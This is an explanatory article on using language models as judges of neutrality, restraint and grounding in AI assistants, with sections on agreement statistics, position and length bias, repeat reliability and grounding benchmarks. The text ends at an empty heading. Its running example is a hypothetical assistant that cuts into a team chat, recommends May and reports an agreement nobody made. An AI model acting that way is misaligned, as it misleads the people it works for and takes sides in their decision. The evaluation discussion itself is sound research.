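# Language models as judges of neutrality, grounding and restraint in AI assistants: reliability and known failure modes

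## How a language model grades a soft criterion

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Developers use LLM judges because people can read only a small part of what an assistant writes, and a program can check only some of what matters in it, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. A program cannot check whether an assistant was neutral, tactful, or right to stay quiet. Neutrality and tact are soft criteria, which means they have no answer key. Several quite different responses can meet them, and a response that meets them in one setting can fail in another.

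*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, names two assistants that work in team chats, Anthropic's Claude Tag in Slack channels and Microsoft 365 Copilot in Teams. Suppose an assistant like these is in a chat where three colleagues are deciding whether to launch a product in April or May. Ana wants April because of a trade fair. Ben replies that the tests may not be finished by then, and Ana asks whether he could have results by the 14th. Twelve seconds later, before Ben has answered, the assistant writes that the team seems to have agreed on May and that May is the safer choice.

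The developer wants to grade this assistant on neutrality, non-interruption and grounding. Neutrality means not favouring one side of a contested question, though each evaluation defines this differently. Non-interruption is a form of restraint, which means not speaking, taking sides or adding material unless the situation calls for it. A statement is grounded when it is supported by the supplied document or by what the participants actually said. The assistant's one sentence fails all three criteria because it recommends May, cuts in on a question meant for Ben, and reports an agreement that nobody made.

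Here, "grounding" always means support by a source. Linguists use the word for the effort speakers make to establish that they have understood one another. That sense goes back to Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991), and *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies it to people working with AI.

### One judge call, step by step

A rubric is the written instructions for what a judge should look for and how to score it. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) includes the full rubric for judging an AI assistant that facilitates timed text discussions among three people. At each point, the assistant may speak or keep silent. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, compares two possible reactions to the same moment.

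The judge receives the task as the participants saw it, the session clock, the transcript so far with the elapsed time beside each message, and the two reactions, A and B. A reaction is either a message or a marker for silence. The prompt leaves out everything that happened afterwards, such as whether Ben went on to answer. Each reaction may include the facilitator's reasons, which the judge has to treat as claims and check against the transcript.

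Before it looks at either reaction, the judge must assign the conversation to one of six states (productive, opening or shallow, confused, stalled, unproductive, settled) and quote the messages that show it. The state determines what counts as good timing. It is a fault for the assistant to interrupt a productive exchange, however long it has been quiet, or to stay silent in a stalled one. Ana and Ben's exchange is productive because they are answering each other's reasons without long gaps, and in that state an open question from one participant to another is a reason for the assistant to wait.

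The judge then gives each reaction a timing score from 1 to 5. A message also gets a content score, which starts at 5 and runs into ceilings. A false claim about the discussion limits it to 2. Endorsing or criticising a stance, or announcing a decision the group has not made, limits it to 3, as does brusqueness towards a participant. If it is unclear who should answer, the limit is 4. Good phrasing cannot buy back what a ceiling takes away. The overall score is

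$$\text{overall} = \begin{cases}(\text{timing} + \text{content})/2 & \text{for a message}\\ \text{timing} & \text{for silence.}\end{cases}$$

The sentence about May might score 1 for timing and can score at most 2 for content, which would give it at most 1.5 overall. Silence at that moment would score 5 and rank higher.

The formula builds in a preference for good messages over silence when either choice is defensible. If both score 3 for timing, a message with flawless content scores 4 overall and beats silence, while a message that scores 1 for content drops to 2 and loses. No message can beat a silence that scores 5, though one can tie it. Someone more worried about talkative assistants would weight timing and content differently, and no fact about the conversation would prove either weighting wrong.

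The judge returns its verdict as JSON, a text format that software can read, containing the state and the evidence for it, the scores with a one-sentence justification for each, and a winner or a tie. Ordinary code shuffles which reaction comes first, turns the verdict into a tie if the overall scores are equal, and records a tie without calling the judge when both reactions are silence. Liu and colleagues count a win as one, a tie as a half and a loss as zero, and take the average. Over 736 such moments, a facilitator working from rules that a language model had learned scored 61.4% against facilitators with hand-written instructions, where 50% would be parity. This score measures the judge's preferences, and how well it reflects people's preferences depends on how well the judge agrees with them.

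### One response, two responses, or one requirement at a time

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge as a function that takes the item to grade, the criteria, the type of comparison and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result, an explanation and sometimes feedback for improvement. Judges differ most visibly in the type of comparison they make.

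In pointwise judging, the judge scores one response by itself. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example for a three-person chat, in which an evaluator model reads the latest messages and predicts, from 0 to 100, how helpful each of three interventions would be "right now": a summary, a nudge to quiet or off-topic participants, and a devil's-advocate challenge. A strongly needed intervention scores 80 to 100 and a counter-productive one 10 to 30. A summary scores lower if there was already one in the last five messages. Pointwise scoring is convenient because it needs no second response to compare, but a score such as 65 can't be interpreted until someone sets the threshold above which the assistant should speak.

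Pairwise judging, in which the judge picks the better of two responses, avoids that decision. Liu and colleagues use it, and MT-Bench, which *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls the most widely used test of judges, consists of such pairs. But a win is only relative, so the more polite of two interruptions wins even if neither was warranted.

An atomic rubric breaks the criterion into single yes-or-no requirements, and the judge grades each one separately. For the launch discussion, one requirement could be that the message recommends neither month, and another that every agreement it reports appears in the transcript. In MSI-Bench, the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is given the transcript, labels for the scene and the type of case, one requirement, and the assistant's output. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) has the judge return the question, a justification,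 and a yes or no, and uses the share of yes answers as the score.

Small questions are easier to answer and audit, but someone still has to combine the answers into a score. Xiong and colleagues report both the share of individual requirements met and the share of cases in which every requirement was met. Gemini 3.1 Pro, their strongest model in English, scored 78.0% on the first measure and 66.8% on the second. The choice of measure matters for soft criteria. A message that is neutral and well timed but false would meet two of three requirements on the first measure and fail the second, and few teams would consider it two-thirds acceptable.

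### What changes without an answer key

*MP-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents in group conversation, simplifies grading by using an answer key for questions about what was said. The judge, GPT-5, gets the correct answer in its prompt alongside the answer to grade, so it mostly has to compare two texts.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much a reference answer and a rubric help a judge. Their pointwise prompt contains the instruction, the response, a reference answer that would deserve the top mark, and a rubric describing each mark from 1 to 5. They compared the judge's scores with human scores by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as judge, the full prompt gave a correlation of 0.666. This fell to 0.638 without the reference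 answer, 0.591 without the rubric, and 0.487 without either. The rubric therefore mattered more than the reference answer, which is encouraging for soft criteria, where the judge has only a rubric. But the tasks included reasoning and tool use, where it is fairly clear what a good answer looks like. The hard part of grading a criterion such as "do not interrupt" is writing an equally precise rubric.

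Soft criteria are hard to grade when several responses may be equally good. If Ben has still not replied after a minute, the assistant could ask him by name, post the test schedule, or keep waiting, and a judge using a reference answer with only one of these would penalise the other two. The judge also needs context, such as how long Ben has been silent, because "Ben, when will the results be ready?" is helpful after a long gap but a nuisance after twelve seconds.

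An assistant may also succeed by leaving something out. Xiong and colleagues describe a family kitchen in which a parent quietly asks the voice assistant to order a birthday present and keep it secret from the daughter. When the daughter later asks what the arriving parcel is, a fluent and accurate answer fails because it reveals the present, yet a checker that looked only for correctness would give it full marks.

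When an assistant does nothing, a judge cannot tell from the output alone whether it followed a conditional rule or ignored it. Shergadwala calls this problem "counterfactual blindness". For example, if the rule is "if the discussion stalls, re-engage the group" and the assistant wrote nothing, either the discussion had not stalled and silence was correct, or it had stalled and the assistant ignored the rule. Shergadwala, who was auditing applications for human resources departments, left such rules out of the test. Doing the same for a group-chat assistant would leave out most of what matters, because nearly every rule about restraint is conditional.

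Liu and colleagues use the six states to get around this problem. Their judge must first determine the condition from the transcript, then grade the action. The method works to the extent that the transcript shows the condition, and the grade depends on that one classification. If the judge classified the launch discussion as "opening or shallow", it would grade silence as a timing fault instead of the right choice.

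Evaluations also disagree on what their criteria mean, so two scores with the same label may not measure the same thing. The judge prompt in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) describes an interruption as cutting another participant off mid-sentence or speaking over them disruptively. Nobody can do that in a text chat, so an interruption there has to be a matter of timing. Liu and colleagues treat announcing a decision that hasn't been made as a breach of neutrality, but another evaluation could equally treat it as a grounding failure. Even the meaning of fluency varies between studies. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at work that reused SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original annotators had rated the quality of individual sentences from 1 to 5, with five summaries side by side. Later studies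 asked LLM judges to rate fluency on scales up to 3, 10 or 100, and one of them didn't define the word.

### Agreement, and agreement by chance

When there is no answer key, researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters, though choosing the raters is a problem of its own. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Raw agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other, which is normal for restraint because most turns in a conversation are not interruptions.

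A judge that detects some interruptions and a judge that detects none can have the same raw agreement with people. Suppose people mark 10 turns out of 100 as interruptions. Judge A flags nothing, which it could do without reading the chat. It agrees with the people on the 90 harmless turns, so its raw agreement is 90%. Judge B flags 10 turns and is right about 5 of them. It agrees with the people on those 5 and on 85 of the harmless turns, so its raw agreement is also 90%.

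Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The people say "interruption" 10% of the time and judge A never does, so by chance they agree on $0.10 \times 0 + 0.90 \times 1 = 0.90$ of the turns, and

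$$\kappa_A = \frac{0.90 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0.$$

Judge B says "interruption" 10% of the time. Chance agreement is $0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.90 = 0.82$, and

$$\kappa_B = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

Kappa also has weaknesses in lopsided cases like these. If judge B had been right about 6 of its 10 flags instead of 5, its kappa would have been 0.56, so a single interruption can change the result noticeably. And if both raters give the same single verdict to every item, the formula divides zero by zero. Shergadwala therefore prefers another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which assumes that raters agree by chance only where they are uncertain. AC1 suits Shergadwala's purpose of checking whether a judge repeats its own verdicts, but it would work badly here because it rates judge A, which never flags anything, slightly above judge B (about 0.89 versus 0.88).

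Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two raters or the scores are graded. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters disagree systematically.

A judge's agreement with people is also usually compared with human–human agreement, the extent to which human raters agree with one another on the same items. Liu and colleagues had 20 annotators compare pairs of reactions at 50 moments, with four votes per moment. Using their final rubric, the judge agreed with the majority on 80% of the moments, for a kappa of 0.70. This is a better result than judge B's 90%, because chance agreement is only about a third when there are three possible verdicts. The judge matched an individual annotator's vote 66% of the time, while two annotators matched each other 47% of the time.

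A rater who always sits near the middle of a group will agree with its members more often than they agree among themselves, so this result doesn't make the judge a better observer than the human annotators. The researchers describe the judge as a stand-in for the median annotator. All its misses fell on moments where the annotators had no clear majority. The sample of fifty moments is small, and the team revised the rubric after studying where the judge and annotators differed. If they used the same moments to revise the rubric and to calculate the 0.70 figure, that figure may be somewhat too high.

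### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues write that random error makes a judge unreliable and systematic error makes it invalid. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, defines a valid score as one that can be meaningfully interpreted as a statement about the predefined concept it is supposed to assess.

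Of the two, reliability is much easier to test, since running the judge again is enough, but it is also easy to overrate. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always chose the first of two responses would be perfectly consistent. Shergadwala ran four judges repeatedly over the same outputs and got the same yes or no more than 99% of the time, but the justifications were less stable. On questions that required counting words, the most common justification accounted for as few as 19% of the runs, because the judge kept arriving at different counts.

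Judges make several systematic errors that are common enough to have names. A judge with position bias favours a response because it comes first or second, and one with verbosity bias favours longer responses whatever their quality. Self-preference means favouring the outputs of the judge's own model or model family, and tie aversion means picking a winner where people see no difference. A judge of restraint can also be too lenient about either unneeded interventions (speaking when silence was right) or missed ones (staying silent when speech was called for). *When2Speak* (2026), a dataset on when a model should join a group conversation, keeps separate rates for the two errors. This is sensible because an assistant can bring either rate to zero by always speaking or never speaking.

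A judge free of all these biases could still be invalid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading, which irrelevant changes cannot affect. They say the verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and should change when a small edit alters that quality. In the launch discussion, rewording "Ben prefers May" as "Ben would rather have May" should not change the grade for grounding, but replacing it with "the team prefers May" should.

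Researchers tested seven judges on scientific claims that went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits mattered. At a setting where the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, they changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim more certain, for instance by removing "may". The test didn't use chat messages, but an assistant that summarises a discussion can make both mistakes, and such a judge is more likely to miss a tentative remark being restated with more certainty.

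Even a capable judge can also give invalid grades if it is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case from a system of cooperating AI agents. The study was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but its scoring counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report that a teammate had made a mistake. Labels from three capable judges showed the same fault when scored the same way. In the group chat, an assistant that wrote "Ben put the fair in March, but the invitation says April" would be marked down for the word "March". The error falls hardest on assistants that point out mistakes, so it does not average out as noise would. A developer comparing a version that corrects people with one that lets errors pass could conclude that the careful version invents more.

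## Position and length bias measured across 21 judges

Researchers have measured position bias and verbosity bias mostly on MT-Bench, which is also the source of the claim that LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning and coding. Every question has a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. Then 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and both GPT-4 and the people could declare a tie.

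On the first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Both figures leave out ties. The GPT-4 figure also leaves out pairs where its verdict changed when the answers swapped places, because Zheng and colleagues counted those as ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with one another 63% of the time.

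The 85% is also an average over easy and hard pairs. GPT-4 matched people about 70% of the time when the two models were close in quality and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. When a developer compares two versions of the same assistant, agreement is usually at the lower end of that range.

The same paper tested judges using a prompt with instructions to avoid position bias and ignore length, but the judges still showed both biases. Given two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and in 30% of cases it favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. To test length bias, the researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list above the original, so a five-item list grew to ten items with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1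 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

### Swapping the order

Norman and colleagues tested 21 newer judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 human preferences; JudgeBench, with 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. To measure agreement, they compared each judge's verdicts with the benchmark's labels. To measure consistency, they repeated the MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparisons three to five times with 17 of the judges. They also used MT-Bench to measure how much an answer's position and length affected each judge's verdicts.

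The researchers test for position bias by showing the judge each pair of replies twice, in opposite orders. Suppose the judge compares X and Y, two replies to Ana and Ben. It prefers X if it picks X in both orders, but if it picks whichever reply comes first, its verdict depends on position, and a single comparison with X first would have falsely recorded a preference for X.

RewardBench's standard loading code always puts the preferred response first, so a judge that always chose the first response would get a perfect score. Because the correct label never varies, kappa is zero for every judge. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

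The effect of order was measured in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the order is reversed. Position bias is the distance from an even split, $|P(\text{first wins}) - 0.5|$, computed over both orders together. It ranged from 0.002 to 0.192 across the judges.

A judge can have a high flip rate and almost no position bias. Kimi K2.5 changed its verdict on 9.5% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, but its position bias was only 0.004 because the changes favoured each position about equally. Most of the changes were probably noise, since a single run differed from Kimi's majority verdict on 4.3% of pairs. At that rate, two runs in the same order would disagree on nearly 9%.

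Swapping the order of the responses changed 18.9% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts and 12.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Their position biases were 0.192 and 0.125, respectively. Noise cannot explain these flips, because single runs of each judge matched its own majority verdict more than 99% of the time. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high consistency and position bias a "consistency–bias paradox".

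The published position bias figures do not quite fit the formula. Without ties, position bias can be at most half the flip rate, because a judge that picks the first slot in both orders has only one more first-slot win in two verdicts than a consistent judge. For Qwen that limit is about 0.095, half the reported value. The figures would fit if position bias were calculated as first-slot wins minus second-slot wins. They might also fit if ties counted as failures of the first slot to win, but then a judge that often declared ties would look biased without favouring either slot. In either case, Qwen's and Gemini's verdicts do depend on order, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of about two.

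Other recent papers disagree on whether position bias still matters. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that it has almost disappeared from LLM judges of 2026. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four judges, when forced to choose between two summaries, picked the same slot in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. GPT-oss 120B had the lowest rate, 24%, but it had flipped on only 5.2% of MT-Bench pairs in the audit. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a low position bias in the audit (0.041), but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it chose the second summary both times in 794 of the 908 summary comparisons where order affected its verdict.

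These results are compatible if position matters most when the responses are close and the judge can't declare a tie. The measured bias also depends on the choice of test pairs. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges the same response twice and found a position bias of at most 0.04. Zheng and colleagues found that even the judges of 2023 passed that test, always calling identical answers a tie, but failed on answers that were merely similar. When Soumik swapped real MT-Bench pairs and counted changed verdicts as ties, GPT-4o's ties rose from 14 to 83 out of about 400. Two polite, well-timed messages in a group chat are likely to be close, so order will probably cause more trouble there than the MT-Bench figures suggest.

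A verdict that flips when the two answers swap positions is also less likely to be correct. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with JudgeBench's correct answers. The judges were right on 60–69% of pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the swap and on 47–51% of pairs where it changed, which is no better than chance.

Judges that reason before answering may do better than the audit suggests, because Norman and colleagues turned off or limited built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with extended reasoning were almost immune to position bias on multiple-choice questions and tasks with several documents, but these tasks differ from judging.

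### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

The judges' kappas ranged from 0.376 (GPT-5.4-mini) to 0.511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) on MT-Bench, and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Some of these changes in rank mean little, because fifth and thirteenth place on MT-Bench are only 0.025 apart in kappa.

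GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is much better than GPT-4o, from 2024, at recognising a correct answer, but hardly better at predicting which answer people prefer. On JudgeBench, which tests the ability to recognise correct answers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.606 and GPT-4o scored 0.309. On MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, their kappas were almost the same, at 0.457 and 0.451.

One likely reason is that people disagree about preferences, which limits how well any judge can match them. A developer who wants to grade tact or neutrality can't infer much from a judge's success on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues say the benchmarks measure subtly different things and advise against validating a judge on only one.

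### Ties and chance

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement exaggerates how good judges are. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511, and the gap for the 21 judges ran from 34 to 41 percentage points. They attribute it to chance, on the grounds that two raters choosing among three verdicts would agree about a third of the time anyway. The formula for kappa does not bear this out:

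$$\kappa = \frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.77.$$

For kappa to be as low as 0.511, chance agreement would have to be about 0.69, which is impossible with labels this balanced, so the two figures almost certainly cover different comparisons. The audit's raw agreement, like Zheng and colleagues' 85%, leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa includes them.

Soumik's results let readers check this. They cover 400 MT-Bench comparisons, with ties counted throughout, and all five judges also appear in the audit.

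| Judge | Raw agreement without human ties (Norman and colleagues) | Raw agreement with ties (Soumik) | Kappa (Norman and colleagues) | Kappa (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 66.0% | 0.447 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 65.0% | 0.451 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 65.0% | 0.465 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 63.5% | 0.437 | 0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 58.0% | 0.440 | 0.358 |

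For four of the five judges the kappas nearly match, so the audit's kappas seem to include ties. If so, ties account for GPT-4o's drop from 83% to 65%, a little under half of the gap, and correcting for chance accounts for the rest, from 65% to a kappa of 0.44. The split is approximate because Soumik used a smaller sample and a different prompt.

Ties lower agreement with people so much because most of these judges rarely declare them, a tendency called tie aversion. People called 97 of the 400 comparisons a tie and Gemini 2.5 Pro called only 12, so it must have disagreed with people on at least 85. Declaring more ties isn't enough to ensure agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 declared 98 but had the lowest agreement of the five judges, because its ties were often on different pairs from people's.

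People also reach only "moderate" agreement with each other on this task. Applying the same correction to Zheng and colleagues' figures for agreement between people, with ties included, gives a kappa of roughly 0.43 for first-turn answers and 0.49 for second-turn answers. A judge with a kappa of 0.45 therefore agrees with a person about as well as another person does, though Norman and colleagues are right that 85% makes the agreement sound better than it is.

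For a soft criterion, it matters a great deal whether a figure includes ties. Excluding them removes the cases in which people find both responses equally acceptable, so the figure measures only how the judge does when people see a clear winner.

### A length statistic close to zero

Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is no longer a pressing concern under standard pairwise rubrics. They measured it as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two responses. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and below 0.005 for 17 of them.

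A value this close to zero can come from the calculation instead of the judge. Suppose X is 100 words longer than Y and the judge picks X in both orders because it is longer. When X comes first, the length difference (first response minus second) is +100 and the verdict is "first". When Y comes first, the verdict is "second" and the difference should be −100, which makes the correlation positive. If the code keeps +100 for both orders, the two cases cancel, and a judge that always chose the longer response would score exactly zero. Norman and colleagues do not specify whether they changed the sign.

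It would be odd for all 21 judges to show almost no correlation between answer length and preference. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which tried out an analysis tool on MT-Bench, showed that answer length correlates strongly with win rate, whether the judge is a person or GPT-4. That correlation is across models, so the one across individual answers should be weaker. But most of the 21 judges match people's clear preferences more than 80% of the time, so they should show some correlation with length even if they have no bias, because better answers on MT-Bench tend to be longer.

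The correlation is a poor test of length bias even when its sign is right, because a positive value could mean either that a judge favours longer responses or that it favours better responses that are also longer. Separating the two requires pairs in which the longer response is no better.

Soumik built 50 such pairs, each with a short answer of about 64 words and a version of about 178 words that elaborated on it without adding facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so zero means no preference. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12. In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time,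 so they could recognise missing content. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which may not resemble how people pad their answers.

This calculation is easy to get wrong. Soumik's earlier analysis confused slot with length, even though the longer version was in the first slot in 34 of the 50 pairs and in the second slot in the other 16. The corrected paper still contains a sentence, apparently left over from that analysis, stating that all the judges prefer conciseness.

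*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 LLM judges it tested, which also counts against the audit's conclusion. The near-zero values are therefore weak evidence that judges have stopped favouring longer answers. Even if the values are correct, they apply only to one prompt and one kind of task, in which a longer answer is often more helpful. They are little guide to how judges treat length in group dialogue, where the right contribution may be one line or nothing.

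### Asking the same judge again

Running a judge repeatedly on the same input measures its noise. Part of this noise comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on 761 MT-Bench comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. In the audit, where temperature was zero, alpha between runs on MT-Bench ranged from 0.888 to 0.992.

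Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the judge more accurate, though. Haldar and Hockenmaier had models judge whether summaries were faithful to their articles. Accuracy was slightly lower at temperature zero than in an average single run with sampling, and highest with a majority vote over three runs. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 69.3%, 69.8% and 72.3%, respectively.

A judge's verdicts can still vary between runs at temperature zero with a fixed model version. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times under these conditions. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5–10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. These flips mostly averaged out, and Gemini's top models were the same in every run, but the Sonnet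 judges' top three or top five differed between about half of the pairs of runs. Ayyagari suspects the way cloud services batch and route requests but did not isolate the cause.

A judge's verdicts can be much noisier on some questions than on others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the trials went against the majority verdict. The rate was 4–6% for the median question but above 20% for 28% of questions. Reproducing the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability took a majority vote over 11 trials. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of this apparent noise may be position bias.

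Shergadwala's study of HR applications found that verdicts were as stable on subjective questions, such as whether an output's tone was constructive or motivational, as on objective ones, such as whether it stayed within a word limit. The stated reasons were stable 35–83% of the time for subjective questions, compared with more than 90% when the judge only had to find specific items in a text.

Shergadwala takes the varying reasons as a sign of fragile judgment, but some of the variation may be paraphrase. The program that grouped the reasons used a threshold strict enough to separate "155 words" from "156 words", so it could also have separated two descriptions of a warm tone that mean the same thing. The finding about verdicts is more useful here. A stable yes or no does not show that a criterion is well defined, so a developer cannot detect a vague rubric by running it repeatedly and comparing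 the verdicts.

A model can score responses consistently and still disagree with human raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small open models, which each scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.275 and 0.340, although the nine human raters correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. Llama's scores averaged 23 points above the human ratings.

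### The proposed validation protocol

Norman and colleagues use their results to propose a minimum check for developers to run before using an LLM judge. The developer reports kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the main figure, measures position bias by showing every pair in both orders, and repeats the test at least three times at temperature zero, with caching off so that the system cannot return a stored verdict. The developer must also test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. If the judge's repeat reliability exceeds 0.95, the developer must confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

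These steps take little effort, and the last one would have caught Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first should also require kappa and raw agreement to treat ties the same way, because otherwise the two figures aren't comparable. The 0.10 limit also needs an agreed method for calculating position bias. The protocol doesn't test for length or formatting bias. Formatting produced the largest bias in Soumik's study, where four of the five judges preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers.

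The larger gap for judging restraint is that MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench all compare responses to a user who has asked for one, so they don't test whether a judge can tell when the assistant should have stayed silent. A judge could pass every step and still prefer sending the message announcing that Ana and Ben's team had agreed on May over sending nothing. To check for this, a developer would have to add pairs in which one option is silence and have people judge them too.

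## Grounding: checking an answer against its source

Grounding should be the easiest soft criterion to judge, because the judge can check the answer against a text. But many different answers can be grounded in the same document, and people disagree about how far an answer may go beyond the document's wording. A prominent test is Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, released in December 2025 as part of a suite of four benchmarks of factual accuracy.

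Each of the 1,719 test items consists of a document, a user's request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), run up to 32,000, and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. In one item, a user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for the people who do that job now. The item writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics, or an interpretation of the author's tone or intent. This makes grading less ambiguous, but it doesn't test whether a judge can work out what someone meant, which is a large part of judging conversations.

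Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each read the whole answer and give a single verdict. The answer is accurate only if every claim in it is grounded or, like a greeting, needs no grounding. A model's score from each judge is the percentage of its answers that the judge accepts, and the benchmark averages the two scores. The judges also check whether the answer addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate, however well grounded it is.

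### One answer, claim by claim

Suppose Ana gives the assistant the invitation to the trade fair, which reads: "The fair runs from 21 to 23 April in Hanover. Exhibitors must register by 10 April. Products on display must have passed safety testing." She asks what the team has to do to show its product. The assistant answers that the team must register by 10 April, that Hanover is the capital of Lower Saxony, and that the safety tests have to be finished before the fair opens on 21 April.

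The judge can quote the sentence in the invitation that supports the registration deadline. The claim about Hanover is true, so a fact-checker would pass it, but a grounding judge should mark it unsupported because the invitation never mentions Lower Saxony.

The claim about the tests is an inference, and raters could reasonably disagree about it. The invitation sets no deadline for testing, but a product can't be on display on 21 April unless it has passed its tests by then. A stricter rater could object that the team might finish testing on the 21st and display the product on the 22nd.

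In FACTS Grounding, the remark about Hanover alone makes the answer inaccurate. Without that remark, the verdict would depend entirely on the inference, so two raters who agreed about everything else could give the answer opposite grades. A benchmark that scored the share of supported claims would give the original answer one third or two thirds, depending on whether the rater counted the inference as supported.

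Longer answers give judges more chances to disagree with people. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares judges' labels with manual labels for 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the manual labels on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. If a judge had an independent 10% chance of disagreeing on each sentence, a five-sentence summary would have a $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$ chance of at least one disputed label.

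### Choosing a prompt for the judge

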